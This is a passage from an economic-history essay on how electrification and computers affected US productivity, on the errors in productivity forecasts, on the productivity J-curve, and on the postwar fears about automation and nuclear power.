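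In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had told engineers' meetings about electric drive. By their accounts, output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to convert and wanted to talk about it, so their results were probably better than average. Still, gains of that size would far exceed any possible coal savings.

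### Why owners waited

Most owners already had a working factory. To get the full benefit of unit drive, they would have had to rearrange it or build a new one, and few wanted to write off equipment with years of use left. Many added motors to the old system instead. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

Separate motors also cost more. Each had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor serving a group needed to handle only the group's average load plus a safety margin. Suppose ten machines each need up to 5 horsepower but rarely work hard at the same time. A single 10-horsepower motor might drive the group, but separate motors would need a total of 50 horsepower. In practice, unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

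The machines were another obstacle, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for separate motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Cheap electricity from power companies also came late. In 1909, 64% of manufacturers' motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves, and many small firms could not afford to generate their own. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased power. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) dates the real momentum of factory electrification to the years after 1914–17, when large regional utilities were replacing factories' own generators and the price of electricity fell substantially relative to other prices.

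Factory records from North Carolina support several of these explanations. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron finds that factories were more likely to convert if they were within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant. Corporations converted more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories with steam engines converted more readily than those with water wheels, whose owners had already sunk money into water power.

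### Power and productivity, 1889–1929

The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), with growth rates calculated from his index of output per hour. They are for 1889, 1899 and so on, the closest available years to the start of each decade.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Growth of output per hour over the previous decade (% a year) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
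|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 2.4 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6 | 75 |

While electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power, growth in output per hour slowed, and then it jumped. Growth in total factor productivity jumped too. David and Wright estimate that in American manufacturing it was 0.2% a year in 1909–19, 5.3% in 1919–29 and slightly less than 2% in 1929–37. Growth accelerated after 1919 in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The First World War does not explain the jump, because output per hour had also grown slowly before the war, by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914.

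In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his 1990 paper, David imagines an observer in 1900 who sees dynamos everywhere except in the economic statistics. A real observer in 1900 could not have made this comparison using the figures above, because they come from indexes that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961.

### What engineers expected electricity to do

In the early 1880s electricity was used mainly for lighting. Edison studied the gas lighting industry in detail before he designed his own system, according to the EPRI Journal (1979). His company encouraged factories to buy electric motors because the motors would use its generators during the day, when few customers needed lamps. By 1889 American factories had about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors. Over a quarter of that was in printing and publishing, where clean and steady power was especially valuable.

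In an 1891 lecture in Philadelphia, the electrical engineer Louis Bell compared electricity with steam. He found that electricity was usually cheaper for small users. Large factories could generally produce power more cheaply with their own steam engines, but Bell thought electricity could be cheaper there too if it came from somewhere with cheap power. He saw it as a means of "transferring power from one point to another", so that a mill no longer needed to stand beside a river or a coal depot. He was right about this, but his idea involved no change inside the factory.

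Other engineers were already considering changes inside the factory. H. C. Spaulding proposed group drive in the same year. Two years later S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, proposed mounting seventeen motors on the ceiling of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, to save floor space and keep the air cleaner. His rivals proposed large motors to turn the line shafts. The owners chose Paine's bid although it was the most expensive.

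Most engineers of the 1890s advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. At an engineers' meeting in 1895, Crocker and his colleagues described giving every tool its own motor as "the extreme view". By 1904 most engineers expected separate motors to replace other methods for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have them. He was right about the direction but about twenty years too early for most factories. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses.

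Some engineers and manufacturers therefore understood the main benefit about two decades before it showed in national productivity. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. An observer in 1901 could have learned more from reports like his than from any national average. But such reports described individual workshops, so they could not show how soon other owners would follow or how much manufacturing productivity as a whole would rise.

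### How much of the 1920s surge electricity caused

Electricity probably accounts for less than half of the surge. According to Damron, David (1990) and Bakker and colleagues (2019) attribute a quarter to a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in 1919–29 to electrification. Crocker's reports lead to a similar figure. If every factory had gained 20–30% during that decade, productivity would have grown by 1.8–2.7% a year, a third to a half of the actual 5.3%. Many factories had converted before the decade or had still not converted by its end, which would lower the share.

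David and Wright call a purely technological explanation "inadequate" and give equal weight to the labour market. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the supply. After 1920, hourly industrial wages relative to the general price level were 50–70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly line also spread quickly in the 1920s, partly because Ford openly promoted it, and some of the new machinery for moving materials did not need electricity.

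David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another. Industries where output per hour grew fastest also tended to have fast growth in output per unit of capital, which rose most where electrification had gone furthest. If employers had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per hour rose. But we can't tell from these patterns how much of the gain came from motors and how much from better management, since a firm building a new electric factory would probably have reorganised its workforce too.

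The timing also depends on when factories changed from group to unit drive, which nobody measured directly. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 48 percentage points between 1899 and 1919 without any acceleration in productivity, and by only 25 points in the 1920s, when productivity surged. David and Devine explain this by the change to unit drive, but Devine had to infer its date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. Data on motor capacity offer some support. Total horsepower per unit of capital had been roughly flat since 1889 but rose by 36% between 1919 and 1929, as one would expect if owners were buying a separate motor for each machine. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) links the surge to "secondary" motors, which drove tools and machines on the factory floor. These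 are only a rough proxy for unit drive, because they included motors that each drove a group of machines.

Damron comes closest to directly testing whether electrification raised productivity. He followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 and compared changes in mills that electrified with changes in mills that did not. Electrified mills raised both output and productivity, and their additional capital and energy explained little of the increase in output per worker. They did not run more night shifts or switch to better products, which rules out two other suggested explanations. These results make it hard to argue that productivity rose for other reasons while electricity happened to spread. They fit the idea that mills reorganised their work, but the records do not include the layout of the machines. The results also do not show how much of the national surge in productivity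 came from electricity, since cotton milling in one state may not represent manufacturing as a whole.

### Whether the delay was typical

Other countries electrified on different schedules, and their productivity responded by different amounts. David and Wright compare total factor productivity in manufacturing in three of them.

| Country | Earlier growth (% a year) | Growth during the surge (% a year) |
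|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–19) | 5.3 (1919–29) |
| Japan | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) |
| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–37) |

Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903 at the latest, and by 1930 Japan's factories were more electrified than America's. Many small weaving workshops and match factories had no steam engines to replace, so they went straight from hand work to machines with small motors. The evidence that Japan adopted electricity faster is stronger than the evidence that its productivity surged. In an older set of estimates, Japanese manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer newer estimates because they account for changes in working hours and in how intensively firms used their equipment.

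Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before, which is consistent with an effect from cheap power. But the productivity gain was far smaller than in the United States. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, and its employers had less experience of adapting to high wages.

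The forty years that American factories took to electrify are a poor estimate of how long electrification had to take, because the United States pioneered the technology while it still had thousands of usable steam-powered factories. Japan and Britain could adopt a system that Americans had already spent decades working out. David and Wright also suspect that the First World War held back investment in unit drive, which would have made the American delay longer and the later surge larger.

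David never offered the dynamo as a timetable for other technologies. In 1990 he wrote that his comparison with the computer "would have many limitations if taken very literally". In 2000 he warned that productivity gains from a new general purpose technology are not assured and can be outweighed by money spent on "blind alleys". He also criticised "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts picture a distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead.

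Forecasters can also give electrification too much weight simply because it is so well documented. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, considers it a good comparison for AI, but he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radically new technology.

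## Computers and US productivity forecasts, 1987–2005

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book on American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, and Paul David was trying to solve it when he compared the computer to the dynamo in 1990. In the twenty years after Solow's review, US forecasters missed a surge in productivity that began around 1995, then expected it to last just as it was ending.

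Solow was writing during a long slump in productivity growth. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1998) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterward. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Many people hoped that computers would end the slump, but it continued as businesses bought more of them.

### Explanations offered at the time

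Economists had four main explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity. Computers might still be too small a part of the economy to matter, the statistics might miss their benefits, the benefits might come later, or the benefits might be small.

The first of these explains the most about 1987. Like steam engines before 1830, computers made up such a small share of costs that even rapid adoption added little to growth. If computers account for 0.8% of costs and the stock of them grows by 25% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) cites a 1994 study by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which found that computers contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27% annual growth in output from 1980 to 1992. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned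 unusually high returns, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

Computers seemed to be everywhere partly because firms replaced them often. In 1997, computers made up about 14% of business spending on equipment but only around 2% of the capital stock.

Other economists blamed the statistics. Banks and insurers were heavy users of computers, but a bank's output is hard to define, and the statistics left out the convenience of cash machines. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon examined such errors in 1988 and concluded that they explained only a small part of the slowdown. Some critics argued the opposite, that official price indexes exaggerated how fast computers were improving. They pointed out that a typist with a machine ten times as powerful does not type letters much faster. Triplett replied that the buyer had paid for the extra power whether or not the typist used it.

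The remaining explanations were that the productivity gains from computers were delayed, or that computers were less useful than people had hoped. David's history of factory electrification was the main argument for delay. Paul Krugman considered both explanations in 1993, rejected delay, and worried that productivity growth might fall even further. Sceptics pointed to expensive computer systems that had failed, and some computer scientists thought software design had taken a wrong turn.

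The small-stock explanation implied that computers would add more to growth once firms owned more of them, and they did. But it could not explain why productivity growth had slowed after 1973. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem".

### Forecasts that followed the recent past

The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists since the early 1990s how fast they expect output per hour to grow over the next ten years. N. Kundan Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) compares their forecasts with actual growth.

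| Survey date | Forecast (% a year) | Growth that followed (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5 | 2.1–2.7 |
| 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

These are large errors over a decade. At 1.5% a year, output per hour rises by 16% in ten years, and at 2.7% it rises by 31%. The forecasters of 2004 expected a rise of 28%, and the actual rise was about half that.

Kishor finds that in both cases the forecasters tracked recent growth closely and missed the turning points. They did not raise their forecast of productivity growth until 2000, about five years into the surge. The forecast had reached 2.5% by the time the surge ended, and by 2023 they had cut it to 1.3%.

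Official forecasters did much the same. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the federal budget, projected productivity growth of about 1.2% a year for the next decade. Four years later it projected 2.7%. In the figures published at the time of each forecast, average growth over the previous ten years was 0.7% and 2.2%, so both forecasts were half a point above the recent past. A purely statistical method would have been no quicker to detect the acceleration. Jorgenson and colleagues cite a study that applied a standard trend-estimating formula to the figures available at the time, and its estimate of the trend rose from 1.0% in 1997 to 2.2% in 2001.

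The change mattered to policy. In January 1997 the budget office projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and in January 2001 it projected a surplus of $573 billion for the same year. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of the improvement to the higher productivity forecast.

Interest rates are a possible check on productivity forecasts. If productivity is going to grow faster, new capital will earn more, so real interest rates should be higher. Kishor calculated the surveyed economists' expected real rate by subtracting their ten-year inflation forecast from their ten-year bond forecast. Before 2010, the expected real rate and the productivity forecast tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. From 2011 onwards, they tended to move together, with a correlation of 0.61.

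Kishor suggests that the years of near-zero interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis made forecasters think harder about how growth and interest rates are connected. That may be right, but the productivity forecast has changed sharply only a few times in thirty years, so each correlation is based on very few episodes. Still, the negative correlation means that nobody in the 1990s could have used the survey's interest-rate forecasts to catch the error in its productivity forecasts.

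### How growth of 0.8% became 2.7%

Forecasters in the 1990s had a better excuse than those in 2004 because their data were badly wrong. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of growth in output per hour for 1996, which Jorgenson and colleagues followed through later releases.

| Date of release | Estimated growth in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Early 1997 | 0.8% |
| Early 1998 | 1.9% |
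| Early 2007 | 2.7% |

Growth in output per hour is output growth minus growth in hours worked. Within a year, the bureau had lowered its estimate of hours growth by 0.6 percentage points because of a new survey of working hours. A higher estimate of output growth accounts for the other half point or so of the first revision.

The rest came from later changes in data and methods, which Jorgenson and colleagues do not break down. According to Kishor, one of these changes was that in 1999 US statisticians began counting the software that businesses bought as investment, which is part of GDP. They had previously treated it as a running cost, like electricity. Because software spending was growing fast, the change raised measured output growth.

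Revisions of this size were normal. The first ten estimates for 1996 had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and Jorgenson and colleagues found a similar spread for other years. Most revisions in the years before 2007 were downward, so a forecaster could not have corrected for them by assuming that early figures were always too low.

Kishor's heading for this period is "the data hid the revolution", and the survey's 1.5% was optimistic compared with the published figures. But revisions explain only part of the miss, because raising one year's figure from 0.8% to 2.7% adds less than 0.2 points to a ten-year average. The published average rose so much by 2001 mainly because fast years in the late 1990s replaced slow ones in the late 1980s, and most of those fast years had not happened yet in 1997.

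### Whether better figures would have been enough

The San Francisco Fed research brief *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) tests what a forecaster with revised data could have known in 1997. Its regime-switching model assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. The model uses past growth to estimate the probability that the economy is in a fast period.

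With data up to 2025, the model clearly identifies the late 1990s as a period of fast productivity growth. This is partly hindsight, because the estimate for 1996 also uses growth in 1999 and 2003. When the San Francisco Fed's economists reran the model with data ending in 1997, the probability of fast growth was rising but far from conclusive, and it was higher for output per hour than for total factor productivity. They used revised figures, so a forecaster at the time would have been even less certain.

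A simplified example shows why a single year's figure settles so little. Suppose that output per hour grows by 1.4% a year on average in slow periods and 2.8% in fast ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from year to year. A forecaster begins with a 20% probability that a fast period has started, which is odds of 0.25. Each new figure changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the figure in a fast period ÷ its likelihood in a slow period)

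The first estimate of productivity growth for 1996, 0.8%, is less than half as likely in a fast period as in a slow one, so it lowers the probability of a fast period to 10%. Using the final figure of 2.7% instead raises the probability to 27%. A slow period is still more likely, and it would take four years in a row at 2.7% to push the probability of a fast period above one half.

The San Francisco Fed's economists also applied the model to the present. For the last quarter of 2025, it gave a 57% probability of a fast-growth period based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. A similar gap opened in mid-1996, when firms were buying a lot of equipment, which raises output per hour even if they use their combined inputs no more efficiently. The economists see the resemblance as grounds for "cautious optimism", but it is weak evidence because it comes from one earlier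 boom and the brief does not report how often the model gave similar readings before growth that soon faded.

### Greenspan and Gordon

Some observers expected the surge before the official figures showed it. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said he expected computers and telecommunications to raise productivity appreciably, certainly in the twenty-first century and "quite possibly" beginning before the end of the twentieth. That year the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman broke the productivity figures down by type of business. Productivity grew most slowly among unincorporated businesses, whose output is hardest to measure. This suggested that the official figures might understate national productivity growth.

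Breaking down the average, which anyone with the official figures could have done, showed where the statistics were least believable but not what the true figures were.

Robert Gordon argued in 1998 that there was "something wrong with computers". In his view, they had limited uses in many service industries, each increase in speed and memory was worth less to the user than the last, and much of the time people spent at them produced nothing. As evidence, he noted that firms outside manufacturing had installed most of the computers, yet growth in their output per hour had slowed between 1993 and 1997.

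Evidence from the next few years contradicted his view. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate how much of the acceleration in productivity growth came from information technology, counting both its use across the economy and the rapid productivity gains of the firms that made it.

| Years | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Share of the increase since 1973–95 due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
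| 1973–95 | 1.49 | – |
| 1995–2000 | 2.70 | Almost 80% |
| 2000–05 | 3.09 | 24% |

Gordon accepted in 2000 that computers had raised growth. He attributed part of the surge to the business cycle and the rest to firms installing more computers and to productivity gains in making information technology. He found no sign that computers had made the firms using them more efficient beyond what the extra equipment would explain. In 2004 he argued that the boom owed much to events that would not recur, such as the invention of the internet and the rush to replace computers before the year 2000. He expected later innovations to be "second-rate".

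Growth then slowed, as he had expected, but his 2004 forecast deserves less credit than it might seem to. He had been sceptical throughout, and a forecaster who always expects slow growth will be right whenever it arrives. By 2004 he could also see that spending on information technology had stalled. According to Jorgenson and colleagues, growth in that spending fell from 22% a year in 1995–2000 to less than 2% a year after that.

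Greenspan was right about the late 1990s, and he made his prediction before the published figures supported it. But he hedged it with "quite possibly", and the part he called certain, an effect at some point in the following century, could hardly have turned out wrong. He did not estimate the size of the effect or suggest when it might end.

Neither man's argument explains the years from 2000 to 2005, when output per hour grew even faster although information technology contributed less. Part of the faster growth came from a slight fall in hours worked, which left more equipment per hour. Jorgenson and colleagues suggest several causes for the rest, including the business cycle and delayed benefits from the computers firms bought in the 1990s. Gordon was wrong to say that computers had not made their users more efficient if delayed benefits were the main cause, but he may have been right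 if it was the business cycle. Susanto Basu and John Fernald found that total factor productivity growth was linked to earlier growth in information technology, which favours the delayed-benefits explanation.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh had just traced how hard it had been to see the previous turning point in productivity growth, but they then missed the next one. In 2007 they forecast productivity growth of 2.5% a year for the next decade, for a slightly broader part of the economy than the official figures cover. They saw little evidence that growth would return to the low rates of the 1970s and 1980s, but it had already begun to slow. The past decade of fast growth had been a false signal that fast growth would last.

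### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think the official figures mislead even after every revision, because they omit much of the work of adopting a new technology. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off production to redesign the way it handles orders. It makes about 10% less with the same number of workers, so its measured productivity falls. Their redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. Once the new system is running, the ten return to production and the firm makes more than it did before the redesign. Measured productivity then jumps, with no recorded investment to explain it.

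Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, put this into an equation. For a single technology, the error in measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here, s is the share of output that firms invest in the technology, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. The multiplier m is the full value of what firms build for each dollar of recorded investment. If a dollar of software comes with four dollars' worth of uncounted training and reorganisation, m is 5.

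The last bracket determines the direction of the error. While investment grows faster than the existing stock, uncounted output grows faster than uncounted input, and the official figures are too low. When investment slows, they become too high. Suppose m is 5, firms invest 2% of output in software, and true TFP growth is always 1% a year.

| Phase | Growth of investment (g_I) | Growth of capital (g_K) | Measured TFP growth |
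|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% | 8% | 0.44% |
| Later | 3% | 8% | 1.4% |
| Settled | 5% | 5% | 1.0% |

In the early phase, the official figures understate annual growth by 4 × 0.02 × 7 = 0.56 percentage points. On a graph, the measurement error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the multiplier m from the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may represent unrecorded assets. For research and development, they find that a dollar of past spending is associated with about two to three dollars of market value. The correction is still tiny, because such spending has grown steadily for decades. They have no comparable firm-level data for computers and software, so they assume a multiplier of 10, based on an earlier study that estimated it at about 12 with a standard error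 of 4.

The table gives the growth rates from their October 2018 draft, which combine the corrections for research, software and computers.

| Years | Official TFP growth (% a year) | Adjusted TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.53 |
| 2005–17 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Slowdown | 1.23 | 1.68 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reduced their correction to official total factor productivity (TFP). Their draft estimated that the true level of TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 22% above it at the end of 2017. The revised version lowered those figures to 11.3% and 15.9%. The revised estimates imply that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004.

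The missing output is large, but it does not resolve the puzzles of this period. The corrections for computers and software became noticeable only in the 1990s, so they cannot explain what Solow saw in 1987. In the late 1990s, investment was growing so fast that the official figures were too low, so that surge was not the rising part of the J either. In the draft, the correction makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, because it adds more growth before 2004 than afterwards.

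### Whether the J-curve can excuse any weak figure

One objection is that the theory can fit any result. Its defenders can attribute weak measured productivity to continuing investment, and strong productivity to that investment paying off. The multiplier makes this easier because nobody observes it directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on assuming a constant multiplier, and that a higher one in recent years would mean larger errors in recent figures. Someone could therefore explain away the slowdown by choosing a suitable multiplier.

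One of their own calculations could not have shown that the theory was wrong, because it starts from the missing growth and works backwards to the amount of uncounted investment needed to explain it. US growth had fallen from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17, a loss worth $107 billion in the 2017 economy. Firms had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016. For AI to account for the whole loss, firms would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for each of those dollars, which they called "not implausible". They did not claim that AI had caused the loss, and they doubted that it could explain much of the gap in earlier years.

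Estimating m from share prices does not solve the problem, because share prices reflect investors' mistakes. In 1845 British railway shares traded well above what shareholders had paid in, and this method would have counted the difference as hidden capital. The estimates for research spending also rise and fall from year to year with the stock market.

The other terms in the equation are harder to adjust to fit the result, because statisticians publish both how much firms invest in a technology and how fast that investment is growing. If investment is not growing faster than the capital stock, the J-curve cannot explain weak productivity, however large the multiplier. If investment is growing faster but is only a tiny share of output, the J-curve explains very little of the weakness. The theory also does not fit every result. When the economists who proposed it tested it with a fixed multiplier,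 it failed to explain the slowdown after 2004. To use the theory fairly, a forecaster has to choose the multiplier before seeing the productivity figures and not change it afterward.

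## The automation and nuclear revolutions forecast after 1945

A group of prominent Americans announced that computers were making the industrial economy obsolete, thirty years before computers visibly raised US productivity. Others expected atomic power to make energy almost free. Neither revolution came when forecasters expected, so both forecasts were false signals of the kind that histories of steam, electricity and computers leave out.

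### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The 35 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the economist Robert Theobald prepared the text with W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic and the science writer Gerard Piel.

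The committee pointed out that most Americans could buy goods only because they had jobs. If machines made more goods with fewer workers, the displaced workers would buy less, factories would stand partly idle, and still more people would lose their jobs. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked. It gave several pieces of evidence that the process had begun:

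- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961–63, faster than the post-war average.
- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% since 1960. Including people who had stopped looking, the committee thought more than 8 million Americans wanted work, twice the official number.
- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

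The productivity and unemployment figures were accurate enough, but they covered only a few years. Output per hour usually grows fast after a recession, and there had just been one in 1960–61. The job count also started in a year with lower unemployment (4.3% in 1957) than the year it ended (5.5% in 1962), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1944 to date*.

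### The national commission's reply

Congress set up its own inquiry that August. The New York Review of Books described the inquiry's task as exorcising "the specter of technological unemployment" and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. One was Robert Solow, who later wrote that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The other members included the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM.

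In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of a "glut of productivity". Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission accepted that technology was advancing faster, but saw no sharp break and expected none in the next ten years.

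Steady productivity growth can't rule out a revolution in its early years, as steam and electricity show. But it was good evidence against the committee's claim that machines were already putting millions of people out of work. Machines can't replace workers on that scale without a large rise in output per hour.

The commission also asked how long inventions took to reach commercial use and spread. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in 1885–1919 to 14 years in 1945–64. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than before. The commission concluded that most discoveries that would affect the economy within ten years must already be in commercial development. Forecasters can still use that rule, although it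 is based on a few dozen cases.

To explain unemployment, the commission used a simple sum. Unemployment stays level when

growth of output = growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − yearly fall in hours worked

For the late 1960s it expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year, output per hour to grow by 2.8%, and working hours to fall by 0.3–0.4%. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 output had grown by only 2.4% a year.

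Both groups could accept this sum, but they disagreed about whether the government could raise demand fast enough. The Ad Hoc Committee thought recent experience had shown that it could not, whereas the National Commission blamed "passive public policy". Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% in the two years after Congress cut taxes in early 1964, which supported the commission's view.

During 1965, unemployment fell most among the least educated workers, from 7.6% to 5.9% for people with eight years of schooling or less, compared with 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's belief that machines had made unskilled people unemployable. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best. Education affects a person's place in the queue, and total demand determines how far down it employers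 go.

The commission acknowledged the harm to particular workers. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954. The number of farmers and farm workers had dropped from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and many of those who left, a large number of them Black, found only poverty in the cities. The commission rejected the prediction that work was disappearing, but it recommended a guaranteed minimum income, as the committee had.

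### Employment in the following decade

| Year | People employed (millions) | Share of population in the labour force | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 63.8 | 60.0% | 4.1% |
| 1964 | 69.3 | 58.7% | 5.2% |
| 1969 | 77.9 | 60.1% | 3.5% |
| 1974 | 86.8 | 61.3% | 5.6% |
| 1975 | 85.8 | 61.2% | 8.5% |

These figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics contradict the memorandum on almost every point. Employment grew by 17.5 million in the ten years after 1964. The committee had noticed that people were leaving the labour force, but wrongly expected the trend to continue. By 1969, a larger share of the population was in the labour force than in 1956. Women accounted for the rise, while men's participation kept falling.

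The Vietnam War complicates the test, because the committee had argued that military and space spending was propping up employment. War spending certainly helped bring unemployment down to 3.5% in 1969. But employment rose by another 8.9 million between 1969 and 1974, as the war wound down.

Unemployment in 1975 was much higher than when the committee wrote. Automation is a poor explanation, because productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973 instead of speeding up as the committee had expected. Between 1995 and 2000, when computers did help raise productivity growth, unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.0%.

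The commission's own forecasts did better, partly by luck. It published a projection that employment would grow by 26% between 1964 and 1975, and the actual increase was 24%. The projection assumed 3% unemployment in 1975, and the actual rate was 8.5%, but the labour force also grew faster than expected, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. The commission correctly expected farming to lose about a million workers. Like the committee, it did not foresee the productivity slowdown.

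### Earlier fears about machines and work

Alarms like this one predate the steam-powered factory. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) quotes Thomas Mortimer, who hoped in 1772 that he would never see sawmills take the work of thousands of people. Ricardo's chapter on machinery made the worry respectable among economists, but most of them had dropped it by the end of the nineteenth century because living standards were rising.

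The prediction that machines would cause lasting unemployment returned in the Depression. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, until age and death removed the surplus of older workers. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force might be enough to produce all the goods people needed. Thirty years later, farming alone still employs about a quarter of the world's workers.

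Mokyr and colleagues observe that fears about technology often appear when growth is slowing. Clague wrote during mass unemployment, and the Triple Revolution memorandum followed a decade in which unemployment had risen slowly. Forecasters should treat high unemployment during an automation scare as weak evidence that machines are the cause. People look for a cause when unemployment is high, and new machines are an obvious candidate even when weak demand is responsible.

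The fears proved wrong about total employment for two main reasons. Earlier machines could do only a limited range of tasks, so they increased demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products and industries. Observers could easily list the jobs a machine threatened, but not the jobs that did not exist yet, so their estimates leaned towards job losses. The first reason may not hold forever, and Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that machines able to reason and see will be different. They still consider lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely.

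Other fears were justified, as the ruin of the handloom weavers and Engels' pause had shown. Some economists also correctly predicted that people would work much less. Hours per worker in the industrial countries fell from about 2,950 a year in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998.

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes imagined that his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week. The working week in American manufacturing had by then fallen to 50.6 hours, from 59.6 in 1900. At that rate it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015, so Keynes went much further than the trend, and even the trend overestimated the decline.

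Mokyr and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, of thinking that progress was nearly over. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the more important laws of physical science had all been discovered, two years before Einstein published special relativity. In 1938, after ten years of depression, the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation and population growth were running out. The depression was a false signal, because the industrial countries' fastest decades of growth began shortly afterward.

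### Nuclear power

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous nuclear forecast when he told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the longer passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, he also expected an end to great famines, fast and safe travel under the sea, and much longer lives.

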